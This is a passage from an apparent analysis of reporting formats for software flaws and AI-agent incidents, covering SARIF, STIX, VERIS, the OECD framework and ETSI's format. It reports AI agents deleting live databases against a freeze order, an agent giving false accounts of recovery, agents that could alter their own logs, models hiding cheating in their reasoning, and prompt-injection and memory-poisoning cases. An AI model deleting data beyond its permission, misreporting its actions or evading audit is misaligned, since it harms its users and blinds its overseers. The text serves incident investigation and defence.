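Finally, a fingerprint helps software recognise the same finding in later scans. If someone adds five lines at the top of diagnostics.c, the same mistake moves to line 47. The OASIS specification therefore requires a fingerprint to stay the same for logically identical results and to differ for distinct ones, "to the extent that it is feasible".

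SARIF counts findings much as CVE counts vulnerabilities. OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Plus Errata 01* (2023) allows a result to list several locations only if the repair has to change all of them. A word misspelled twice in a manual makes two results, because a writer can correct each misspelling separately. A misspelled variable name can be one result with many locations, because the program won't compile if the programmer corrects only some of the occurrences.

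### From Microsoft to GitHub

SARIF began at Microsoft. In Microsoft's *Caesar, standards, and SAST* (2021), Michael Fanning, one of the standard's editors, recalls spending 12 months getting one scanner's results into the Windows team's systems. The Windows team later contributed its own scanner to Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment, which went much more smoothly. Apart from launching the scanner, the only point of contact between the two teams was its log file. As long as the file's format stayed the same, each team could work to its own schedule.

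OASIS formed a committee in 2017 to turn this idea into a standard, and announced the approval of version 2.1.0 in June 2020. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) reports that many static analysis tools have since adopted it.

One explanation is that GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, gave tool makers a reason to support SARIF. In 2020, GitHub launched a code scanning service that accepts SARIF files from other companies' tools and shows the findings next to the code. A tool maker that supports SARIF can therefore reach programmers where they already work.

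GitHub's service came too late to explain the earliest interest in SARIF, though. According to OASIS's *Industry leaders collaborate to define SARIF interoperability standard* (2017), the committee's early members included several competing tool makers, NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security. The department had paid for earlier software that combined the findings of several tools, so it had its own reasons to want a common format. *Integration of the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format in CogniCrypt* (2019) describes adding SARIF to a research tool so that it could work with a planned server that collects findings for programming environments such as Eclipse. In OASIS's approval announcement (2020), the tool maker GrammaTech wrote that SARIF support in its product had "really resonated with customers". That is a vendor's statement in a press release, but it suggests some demand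 existed before GitHub's service could have created it.

GitHub's influence is easier to see later. In *SARIF* (2022), the developer jamacku asked the makers of a program called csdiff to add fingerprints, partly because they would be useful with GitHub. The program could already write SARIF, so GitHub was a reason to fill in one more field. Four more security companies, including Snyk and Sonar, began sponsoring the committee that year, according to OASIS's *Influx of Cybersecurity Leaders Sign On to Support New Version* (2022). GitHub's influence could explain the new sponsorships, but so could the format simply becoming common.

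SARIF was probably also adopted because it is easy to produce. A valid file needs little more than the tool's name and one message. When the committee discussed which fields tools should leave to other software, a member on the OASIS mailing list wanted to tell vendors, "Don't worry! Someone else can fill out this field". Microsoft also wrote a converter for Bandit, another project's scanner. GitLab's *Explore OASIS Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF)* mentions this converter and considers whether GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, should adopt SARIF or at least export to it.

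The large-consumer explanation is about half right. Microsoft was a large consumer from the start, and companies with several tools wanted to combine the results. GitHub then gave every tool maker a reason to support SARIF, and probably had more effect on which parts of the format they filled in.

### What GitHub reads

The SARIF standard defines 29 properties for a single result. GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning* lists nine that the service uses. The service ignores the others. The table shows how GitHub handles some of what SARIF can record.

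| Information | In the standard | On GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Every place that the repair must change | Only the first |
| Identity over time | Any number of partial fingerprints | Only one, based on the flagged line |
| Severity | A level, and a rank from 0 to 100 | The level, and a separate GitHub score |
| CWE class | A link to a taxonomy | Link ignored |
| Path through the code | Code flows, graphs and call stacks | Code flows, up to 1,000 steps |
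| Suggested repair | A list of fixes | Ignored |
| Decision to disregard a finding | A list of suppressions | Ignored |

A valid SARIF file can therefore show nothing on GitHub. Fanning's article includes a minimal valid file with one message and no location, but GitHub displays only results with a location. A tool maker that wants programmers to see a CWE number on GitHub has to put it somewhere else, such as in a tag or the help text.

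GitHub's own severity score runs up to 10 and uses nearly the same bands as CVSS. But each score applies to a whole rule, so every finding under that rule gets the same score. For example, command injection in a public web page scores the same as command injection in a test script that runs only on the programmer's computer.

GitHub's choices are reasonable for a service that shows alerts to programmers. But when tool makers treat GitHub's list as the standard, a company that wants to use the other 20 properties may find them empty. GitHub's *About SARIF output* notes that many features of the specification are "optional", and a tool maker has little reason to fill in an optional field that its largest consumer ignores.

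### Old findings that look new

Fingerprints are meant to stop a scanner from reporting the same mistake as new in each scan. GitHub needs the rule's identifier and the file's path to stay the same between scans. If the path changes, it closes the old alert and opens a new one. If a company gave its programmers 30 days to fix each alert, the 30 days would start again every time someone reorganised the folders.

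Some tools can't guarantee stable rule identifiers either. The source code of HLint, a tool for the programming language Haskell, includes a comment that its identifiers might change. If a tool leaves out the fingerprints, one method of uploading the file to GitHub tries to calculate them from the source code, but another doesn't, so users may see duplicates.

Separate defects can also end up with the same fingerprint. When csdiff's developers discussed how to calculate fingerprints, one of them pointed out that several defects can have identical fields. GitHub would then show them as one.

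The standard doesn't specify how to compare fingerprints. A tool can supply several partial ones, each based on a different feature of the finding, and the software that receives them may combine them in any way. Suppose a result has three partial fingerprints and two still match after an edit. A system that requires one match or a majority will treat it as the old finding, while one that requires all three will treat it as new. The committee knew that matching findings was difficult, since its discussion in OASIS's *partialFingerprints* (2018) included a vendor whose matching method sometimes gave the same finding a new identifier.

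### Shared syntax and shared meaning

SARIF guarantees that a program can find the severity level in each file, but not that two tool makers mean the same thing by "error". OASIS likewise warns that a finding with a higher rank from one tool isn't necessarily more important than a finding with a lower rank from another.

*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) describes running several analysis tools on the same code and combining their results in one viewer. SARIF made the comparison significantly easier, but the tools still grouped mistakes into classes differently. All of them were supposed to detect buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, but their results differed. IKOS was the most rigorous but missed a memory leak that Clang-tidy found. Most of the tools covered integer overflow, but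 only one covered overflow in numbers with a decimal point.

This is one team's experience with one codebase, so it can't show how often such tools disagree in general, but it shows why a missing finding is hard to interpret. If IKOS reports no leak, the code may have none, or IKOS may have missed it. Someone who counts findings across tools will also count one mistake twice if two tools give it different rule names and line numbers.

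Links to CWE could help match findings from two tools with different rule names, because both could point to the same class. But one tool might link to a specific class and the other to its parent, as different CNAs do, and GitHub doesn't read the links.

Even when a SARIF file parses correctly, software that needs the report's meaning has to reconstruct it. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities and also receives SARIF reports from outside. The descriptions in these reports were often ambiguous or incomplete, so one module uses fixed rules and a language model to match each report to bugs the system has already found. Another module uses three maps of which functions call which to work out whether the program can reach the flagged code.

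### Formats for incidents and threats

SARIF describes mistakes in code. Security teams have other formats for attacks and their consequences, and these have had more trouble with adoption.

IODEF (Incident Object Description Exchange Format) is an internet standard for incident response teams. *Management Incident Lightweight Exchange (MILE) Implementation Report* (Inacio and Miyamoto, 2017) lists related standards for phishing, transaction fraud and the transport of reports, and collects descriptions of software that uses them. The format therefore had users, but *Incident Object Description Exchange Format Usage Guidance* (Kampanakis, 2017) explains that its many options made it hard for practitioners to build tools. The guidance was written ten years after the format's first version to get vendors to adopt it faster.

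STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) became the usual format for sharing information about threats, such as who is attacking, how, and from which internet addresses. MITRE developed it with the US Department of Homeland Security and introduced it in 2012. The early version allowed several ways of describing the same threat and was hard to parse, so OASIS standardised a simpler one in 2017. Many providers kept sharing data in the old version, and a server that uses TAXII, the companion protocol for sending STIX data, can't offer both.

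To find out what people share, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, collected about 10.4 million STIX objects from ten public sources, covering 2014 to 2023. Removing duplicates left 6.4 million. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90 percent of the data. STIX has a place for rules that security software can use to detect an attack, but only 0.09 percent of the "indicator" objects contained one. In over half of the indicators, the information was in ordinary prose that a person has to read, which the format is meant to avoid.

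The content was also often wrong or late. Jin and colleagues found that 19 percent of the data on threat actors was incorrect, even though they accepted any known name for a group. (North Korea's Lazarus Group also appears as "Guardians of Peace" and "Whois Team", much as the NFS vulnerability went by different names before CVE.) The signature of the first sample of the WannaCry ransomware took 96 days to appear in one source and 109 in another.

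These figures cover only free public sources. Jin and colleagues excluded 19 closed or paid services, whose data may be better. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) attributes patchy adoption to the specification's complexity, but its figures match those of Jin and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence. Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because SARIF is complex too. A code scanner already has the file, line and rule when it reports a mistake, and malware scanners produce signatures automatically. But somebody has to research an attacker's identity and motives, and a standard field doesn't reduce that work.

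VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing) mainly standardizes the terms used to describe incidents. As the Center for Threat-Informed Defense explains, it describes an incident along four axes: the actor, the action, the asset and the affected attribute of the asset. Each axis has a fixed list of values, so analysts can count incidents without interpreting free text. A public database contains incidents coded this way, and the project's page, *Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS)*, maps VERIS to ATT&CK and to a common list of security controls. Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) reports that the Australian state uses parts of VERIS in its standard for reporting security incidents.

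Fixed lists work less well when something new happens. VERIS can easily record the asset in the Replit deletion, a database, and the damage to its availability. The actor is harder to classify, because the choices are outsider, insider and business partner. An analyst could call the agent an insider because it had legitimate access, or a partner because Replit supplied it. If two organisations chose differently, both records could be counted, but they would attribute the same incident to different kinds of actor.

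### SARIF and AI agents

ATLANTIS is an AI system that reads SARIF reports about ordinary code. SARIF can also report some flaws in AI systems themselves, because an agent's source code and configuration are files with lines. For example, a scanner could flag the line that gives an agent write access to a live database.

An agent's actions are harder to describe in SARIF. A code flow looks a little like a trajectory, and each step can have a time, a position in the sequence, and a web request with its response. Someone could try to record the Replit deletion as four steps: the customer's order to freeze changes, the empty query result, the destructive command and the false claim about recovery. But the order and the false claim were chat messages, which don't correspond to any line of code. SARIF permits a location with only an explanatory message, but as a rare exception, and GitHub needs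 a file to attach the alert to.

The router's code flow shows what the software will do whenever someone types the wrong text, but an agent's trajectory shows only what happened in one run, and the next may go differently. SARIF can record how many times a result has occurred but has no standard property for the number of attempts, so it can't give a success rate. Matching results by fingerprint is also difficult, because the same flaw can produce different words and tool calls each time.

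EchoLeak shows a more basic difficulty. Scanners that trace untrusted data rely on small rules about each function it passes through. One example, from the OASIS mailing list, is that text a function extracts from untrusted text is also untrusted. Nobody has a comparable rule for a language model. The only safe one would be to treat everything Copilot writes after reading an outsider's email as untrusted, and a scanner with that rule would flag nearly every answer.

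SARIF lets tool makers add their own properties, so a company could store the prompts, tool calls and number of attempts there, and the file would still be valid. But another company might use different names for the same information or count attempts differently, and GitHub would ignore the added properties.

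## What a report on an AI agent has to record

SARIF lets a company attach prompts and tool calls to a finding, but it doesn't specify which ones a reader needs. A reader may need many records to understand an agent's failure, because the cause may be far from the damage, in a web page the agent read, a note it saved or a permission someone gave it.

### One input and one output

One line of text is enough to reproduce the home router's vulnerability. A report on an image recognition system can be almost as short, containing just a picture and the wrong label the system gave it.

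Suppose a company has an agent that pays its invoices. In March the agent reads a supplier's web page, where an attacker has hidden a sentence giving new bank details, and saves the sentence to its memory. In May an employee asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. It looks up the bank details in its memory and passes them to a second agent, which transfers the money from the finance department's account to the attacker's.

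The last input was an ordinary request and the last output an ordinary payment, so someone who has only those can't find the cause. They also can't reproduce the failure on a fresh copy of the agent, because the copy's memory is empty. They need the web page, the memory entry and its date, the message between the two agents, and the permissions on the finance account.

Testing may not catch such a failure. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents choose tools, data and other agents while they run, so the combination that fails may never have existed during development. Each part may also work as intended, as in the example, where the memory stored what it received and the second agent paid the account it was given.

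### What each element is for

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and companies, including Microsoft and IBM, to propose 17 elements for reports on attacks against agents. The table combines them into eight groups.

| Element | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Message history | What did people ask the agent to do, and what did it tell them? |
| Reasoning | What did the model write between reading the request and acting? |
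| Data provenance | Where did each piece of outside information come from, and which version was it? |
| Memory reads and writes | When did a bad entry get into memory, and which later tasks used it? |
| Autonomy, by design and in effect | Could a person have stopped the action, and did anyone check it? |
| Tools, available and used | What could the agent do, and what exactly did it do? |
| Identity, delegation and trust | Whose permissions did each action use, who started the task, and which sources could the agent trust? |
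| Architecture, planned and actual | Which agents took part, and what did they tell each other? |

A report needs two entries each for an agent's autonomy, tools and architecture, one describing the design and one describing what happened in the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this distinction with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. The repair depends on both entries. If an agent had permission to delete a live database and did so, the company should remove that permission. If it deleted the database without permission, the company needs to find the hole in its access controls.

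The autonomy an agent has in practice is hard to record. Suppose an agent writes code that exposes private data, and an employee clicks "approve". Formally, a human made the decision, but if the employee was approving a change every few seconds, the agent was effectively working alone. A useful record would include what the employee saw and how long they looked at it. Pustozerova and colleagues list the documentation of autonomy as an open research problem.

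The report needs the exact arguments and responses of each tool call. These help an investigator tell whether a tool was faulty or the agent chose the wrong one, and whether a tool was malicious or a hijacked agent misused a harmless one. The record also has to be readable. If a log shows only the position of an agent's click on a web page, the investigator may not be able to tell that the agent clicked the "approve" button.

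A 2026 case at the startup PocketOS shows why identity belongs on the list. According to the founder's account, reported by ITPro, a coding agent was assigned routine work in a test environment. It ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem. It then used an API token, a kind of password for software, to delete the live database and its backups in nine seconds. An investigator can't tell from the conversation alone how a task in a test environment reached live data. They also need to know who issued the token and what it allowed.

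Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens among their elements. Recording a token's identifier and permissions would be safer, because a report that contains a working token gives every reader the token's access.

They call the scheme preliminary, and their paper doesn't test it on a real report or settle which elements should be compulsory. The experts contributed within their own fields and didn't necessarily endorse the rest, so the list is more a careful collection of suggestions than an agreed standard.

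How much a report has to record depends on its purpose. A public warning might need only the tool, the permission and the type of attack. A report used to reproduce the failure needs nearly everything the model read, and a court may also want proof that nobody changed the evidence. The review *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (July 2026) lists the purpose of incident reports, and therefore the information they need, among the questions the field still hasn't solved.

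### Working back from causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, begin with possible causes and then ask what information would confirm each one. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's error back to working conditions, supervision and company practices. For agents, they propose three kinds of cause:

- System factors are the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data, human feedback, training methods and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), as well as the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools.
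- Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as vague instructions, more tool access than the task needs, or a web page with malicious text.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour and don't assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

The paper illustrates the third kind with an agent that adds payments to a website. The agent might overlook existing code, or fail to realise that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly. It might build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available, or choose the right plan but forget to handle errors.

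Pustozerova and colleagues describe this framework as one for non-security incidents, but its main worked example is EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft Copilot, so the distinction isn't that sharp. Public information shows that Copilot's filters let the malicious email through and then let the data out, but not whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as an outsider's and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues note that investigators would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to narrow this down, and records of Microsoft's defences and fix to judge whether the repair was adequate.

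The two proposals complement each other. Pustozerova and colleagues add memory reads and writes, delegation, trust boundaries and messages between agents, all of which an attacker can exploit. Ezell and colleagues ask for the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, and a log of changes to the system. Pustozerova and colleagues' newer list has no separate element for any of these, although a repeat test means little without them.

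Change logs can also reveal causes that conversations would not. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. Nobody outside the company could have worked this out from users' transcripts, even with thousands of complete ones.

Neither list includes how often the failure occurs when someone repeats the task. Both include the model's written reasoning, which is useful but can mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that the reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, and that training a model not to write about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. An investigator should check the reasoning against the agent's actions.

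### The Replit deletion as a report

The Replit deletion is a good test of the list because so much of it happened in public. The table compares the information in public accounts with what an investigator would still need from Replit's logs.

| Element | Public accounts | Only in the operator's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Message history | Lemkin's posts and screenshots | The full conversation, with times |
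| Reasoning | The agent's later statement that it "panicked" | Any reasoning it wrote before the deletion |
| Data provenance | Empty query results, and missing internal documentation | What the agent retrieved, and why the results were empty |
| Memory | Nothing | Whether the freeze order was still available to the model |
| Autonomy | No enforceable freeze, and a deletion without permission | The settings in force, and any approval step |
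| Tools | Access to a shared database, and "destructive commands" | The exact commands, their order and the responses |
| Identity and delegation | Lemkin gave the agent its task | The account and permissions behind each command |
| Architecture | Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Which model did what, and any other agents involved |

The Stack named the models and noted that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Replit's chief executive, Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. This lack of access would help explain the false claim about recovery, but not the deletion.

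The biggest gap is why the agent broke the freeze. After days of work, Lemkin's order may no longer have been in the model's input. If it was, the model may have taken a ban on code changes not to cover database commands, or it may have interpreted the order correctly and run the commands anyway. Ezell and colleagues would call these failures of observation, understanding and decision-making, respectively. Repeating the order at every step would fix only the first, and a clearer order would fix only the second. A lock that keeps the agent out of the live database would have prevented the deletion in all three cases, so Replit was sensible to start there. But a company that wants its agents to follow other orders still needs to know which failure occurred.

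The agent's own messages don't show when the deletion took place. In one, quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, it told Lemkin that the database "appears empty", as if it had just discovered the problem. It later confessed and rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100, Tom's Hardware reports. Lemkin's first post about the deletion suggested that it had happened between two sessions.

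The accounts differ even on simple facts. TechTarget dates Lemkin's complaint about fake data to 17 July, while The Register dates it to the 18th. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data, but an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. With a log of times and account names, an investigator could probably settle both questions in a few minutes.

The recovery may also have removed some of the evidence. According to the documentation that The Stack quotes, a rollback undid database changes and reset the "AI conversation context". Lemkin's rollback may therefore have removed part of the conversation from his workspace, although Replit may have kept a copy.

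Replit's current documentation, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, describes automatic snapshots that include the conversation, the agent's memory and the database contents. These snapshots cover much of the list, but Replit takes them at milestones, not after every command. A rollback still rewinds the conversation. Customers can move forward again, but if they have made changes since the rollback, the later snapshots end up on a separate branch. Anyone who plans to report an incident should copy the records before starting repairs.

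Public databases have to classify incidents from whatever information is left. The AI Incident Database labels the cause of the deletion as AI, unintentional and after deployment. "Unintentional" is a reasonable guess, but its editors have no log of the agent's reasoning or commands to base it on. Kumar and colleagues have a better rule for such cases, which is to mark a field as missing if the sources don't establish it.

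### Storage, personal data and trade secrets

Complete records of an agent's work take a lot of storage, partly because the model rereads the same text at many steps. If an agent takes 200 steps and its model reads 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at each step, a log of every input contains 20 million tokens, most of them repeated. Storing each new piece of text once and recording when the model read it would save most of that space. This fails if the log only links to a web page, since the page can change. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend storing in full any outside data that has no version number and any memory that the agent can change.

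Companies also have to decide how long to keep the logs. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies, according to Ezell and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to store nothing by default for some approved customers. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies set a default period, extend it when someone reports a problem, and keep logs longer for riskier work, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

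The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. The rules also don't name tool calls, memory writes or delegation as things to log. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. If the company in the invoice example kept its logs for only six months, it would lose the record of the March web page in September. On noticing the missing money at the end of the year, it would know that its agent had used false bank details but not where they came from.

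Longer storage makes the privacy problem worse. An agent that reads email also logs messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. After an attack like EchoLeak, a complete log would contain the confidential documents the attacker wanted. European privacy law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, but it is hard to know in advance what an investigator will need.

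Trade secrets are the other obstacle. A company can show the faulty lines of an ordinary program without giving away the rest. Bieringer and colleagues argue that this is much harder with AI, because reproducing an attack may require the model or its data, which companies keep confidential. Pustozerova and colleagues add that if a company has to report incidents, someone could attack it just to force its secrets into the report.

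Publishing only totals helps protect the details of individual reports, but not completely. Suppose a public body releases figures only for groups of at least five reports. A competitor could file four fake reports in a rare category, wait for a real one, and subtract its own numbers from the total. To prevent this, somebody has to check that reports are genuine, which requires some of the details that the totals were supposed to protect.

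Reports can also help attackers. In a prompt injection, the malicious text is the attack, so a report that quotes it in full before there is a fix lets readers copy it. If an analyst uses an AI agent to sort incoming reports, the agent will also read the text and might follow it.

### Logs that an agent can change

Logs are weak evidence if the agent under investigation can edit them. A coding agent often has permission to change files, which may include its own log. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, a compromised agent might alter the log to hide an attack, and an attacker who knows the reporting scheme might design an attack that leaves no trace in the recorded fields.

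The usual first step in protecting the log is to store it where the agent can add entries but can't change old ones. Software can also give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from that entry and the fingerprint before it. If anyone later changes an entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every fingerprint, so an outsider should keep a recent one for comparison. This takes little effort, and the fingerprint doesn't reveal what the log contains.

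Fingerprints show that nobody changed the entries after recording them, but not that the log is complete. If an agent writes a script that runs an hour later under another account, the agent's own log may show only that it created a file. The operating system and the database need separate logs, and an investigator has to match them even though their clocks may not be in sync. Pustozerova and colleagues see promise in adapting established security methods, but note that researchers have hardly studied how agents might hide evidence.

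### Full evidence with the operator, a smaller record for everyone else

Both groups of researchers separate the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses. In Ezell and colleagues' proposal, the report contains the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, basic facts about the tools, and a redacted log. The company keeps the full logs, change records and details of each tool's state, and gives them to investigators on request. For serious incidents, investigators could also examine the model on the company's premises or through a special connection. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest varying the level of detail depending on whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the incident, or for a court.

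This is probably the only workable arrangement, since nobody could publish complete logs without exposing customers. But it leaves the evidence with the organisation that may be at fault. The operator decides what to redact and can let the logs expire before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that developers have poor incentives to share some findings.

Replit built the agent, ran it and held the logs. Masad promised a full postmortem, according to AI Incident Database's *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025), but Replit doesn't seem to have published one. Its fixes were sensible, but nobody outside the company can check whether they addressed the main cause. EchoLeak has a similar gap, because Microsoft both stated that the flaw affected no customers and had the best access to the evidence.

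Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent body to oversee AI security reporting. If it could demand the full logs, it could check a company's summary without publishing the company's secrets. Ezell and colleagues see a similar role for regulators but warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise. They add that some findings would have to become public for anyone to hold the investigators accountable. An outside body would also need to act before the logs expire, so a report should oblige the operator to preserve them from the day it is filed.

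Customers could hold some of the evidence themselves. SaaStr wants audit trails that cover every AI decision, code change and deployment. If Replit had automatically sent Lemkin a copy of each command and its result, he would have known what the agent deleted and when, without asking the agent.

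## Common record formats for AI incidents: OECD, ETSI and FLARE-AI

Someone with evidence of an AI failure still has to get the main facts to people who can act on them, and nearly every organisation has its own reporting form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. The last column of the table shows what each form's fixed categories describe.

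| Form | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Flaws, tactics |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Flaws |
| OpenAI (content) | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | Harms |
| OpenAI (security) | 4 | 7 | No | Flaws |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | None |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Impacts on systems |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Impacts, harms |
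| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | Domains |
| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Tactics |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | None |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No | None |
| OECD | 7 | 29 | No | Harms |

Forms with more fields don't always collect more kinds of information. MITRE's 53 fields cover 19 of the kinds that Longpre and colleagues looked for, while the OECD's 29 cover 21. Many forms also leave out details the recipient needs. AI companies said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, since a model like Claude is available on a website, through an API and inside other companies' products. Most forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

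Suppose a researcher finds a prompt injection that works on assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and wants to report it to all three companies, CERT/CC, AVID and the AI Incident Database. The six forms have 43 or 44 required fields between them, and many of the answers would repeat the same facts. A researcher who wants to stay anonymous can use only three of the six. Only Google's and CERT/CC's forms have a question about whether the finding is public or soon will be, although recipients consider this information critical for triage.

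Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. If a researcher gives up after the first form, the other organisations may never hear about the flaw, since there is little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors.

The researcher can't copy the categories from one form to the next either. For EchoLeak, Anthropic's form would need the type of flaw (prompt injection), CISA's the effect on the computer system (loss of confidentiality), and the OECD's the harm to people or organisations (such as financial loss). None of these answers determines the others, so software can't convert a report unless the reporter has supplied all of them.

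### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD's common framework, published in February 2025, defines the data a report should contain but leaves the design of the form to others. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started with 88 criteria from four existing schemes: the OECD's classification of AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its AI incident monitor, and the AI Incident Database. It kept the ten that appeared in at least three of these schemes and added 19 others.

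Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

The optional criteria include the country, the industry, the people affected and the system's autonomy. Reporters choose many of the answers from fixed lists so that analysts can count them.

The framework works well for the kind of case it was designed around. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a post on the OECD's site, describes a woman who paid 830,000 euros to scammers who posed as Brad Pitt using AI-generated images and videos. She could report this as intentional misuse that caused economic and psychological harm. She probably wouldn't know which program had made the images, so it makes sense that the product's name is optional.

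The name is also optional for people who do know it. A company could file a valid report about its own product without giving the product's name, the date or the country. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more criteria mandatory, which would solve this. But if each country picks different criteria, a company operating in several will again have to fill in several forms.

None of the four source schemes is a database of software vulnerabilities, which probably explains why Bieringer and colleagues found no fields about attackers. *When it comes to AI incidents*, published on the OECD's site, distinguishes safety from security and suggests two remedies. The framework could explicitly exclude security incidents, or it could add fields that apply only to them. The second seems better, because many incidents are hard to classify as safety or security at first.

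### ETSI's directory and container

ETSI, the European standards body, turned the OECD framework into a file format called the AI Common Incident Expression. It published the first two parts of the specification, TS 104 158, in March 2026.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a directory of places to find information about AI incidents, such as databases, technical specifications and other directories. Each entry describes one of these resources, not an individual incident, and has five required fields: the format version, the type of resource, its name, its address and a contact.

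Because directories can list other directories, nobody has to run a central one. A French regulator could list its database of incidents in its own directory, a Dutch regulator could link to that directory, and software could follow the links. ETSI took this design from GCVE, the decentralised alternative to CVE. It describes GCVE as "newly emerged" and, in the same sentence, as "well-established". (GCVE was less than a year old at the time.)

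The directory helps someone find the French and Dutch databases, but it doesn't help them tell whether both contain the same incident. Part 1 defines an identifier that "uniquely identifies an AI Incident", but neither part has a field for it.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines the "common container", which is the incident record. The record has 30 fields, one for each of the OECD's 29 criteria and one for a version number. Eight fields are required, namely the seven that the OECD requires and the version number.

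Part 3 is planned as a separate container for security information, which is reasonable because ETSI's committee had found a basic split between the needs of AI safety and AI security. The committee's web page, *TC SAI*, lists the first two parts but not the third, though it shows only four documents in all. Until Part 3 is available, security incidents have to go in the common container.

### EchoLeak in ETSI's format

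The table shows how Aim might have filled in the eight required fields for EchoLeak.

| Field | Possible entry | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.0.1 | The text specifies 1.0.0, but the schema specifies 1.0.1 |
| Title | EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Another reporter could choose a different title |
| Description | An outsider's email could make Copilot expose internal data | All the technical detail has to go here |
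| Relation to the AI system | Direct cause | "Contributing factor" fits too, since an attacker must send the email |
| Submitter | Aim's contact details, and "knowledgeable of the incident" | There is no option for a security researcher |
| Supporting material | A link to the public CVE record | None |
| Severity | Hazard | "Serious hazard" is also defensible |
| Type of harm | Economic/property | There was no documented harm, and no option covers a loss of confidential data |

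A policymaker could learn roughly what happened from this record, but it lacks most of what made the CVE record useful to a security team. It has no fields for the CVE identifier, the weakness class or the CVSS vector. It also has none for whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, or what access the attack requires. Aim could put all of this in the description, and the link leads to much of it, but a common format is of little use to a program that still has to find a severity score in prose or follow a link to a different format.

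The 22 optional fields would add some useful facts, including the product, its developer and the action taken. Another of these fields, autonomy, could be misleading for EchoLeak. Copilot mostly answers questions, so an analyst might choose "no-action autonomy (human support)", even though no human approved the leak.

The format leaves out nearly everything that Pustozerova and colleagues wanted to record about agents. It has no fields for tool calls, memory, permissions or the origin of the text that an agent read. It has one optional free-text field for links between several AI systems and another for the steps to reproduce the incident. A report of the Replit deletion would have to put the order to freeze changes, the destructive command and the false claim about recovery all in the description. As with SARIF, reporters have little reason to fill in an optional field unless an important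 recipient uses it.

### Errors in the specification

Some of the format's problems are plain mistakes. ETSI reprints the OECD's table in an annex to Part 2, so it is easy to compare the two:

- The severity levels are "serious hazard", "hazard", "incident", "serious incident" and "incident" again. The OECD's list has "disaster" where ETSI has the second "incident", so the worst category is missing, although Part 1 defines it.
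- The list of tasks omits "content generation". The Brad Pitt scam would therefore have no suitable value for what the AI system did.
- The measures of harm omit the number of people affected. In its place is the word "quantification", without an explanation.

The schema, the file that programs should use to check whether a record is valid, has worse problems. It isn't valid JSON because several lists lack commas between their values, two values lack closing quotation marks, and the date field contains empty entries. A standard parser would stop at the first of these errors. The schema also has "[tbd]" in place of two web addresses, and one field name begins with an extra "A". These errors are in version 1.1.1, the first published version.

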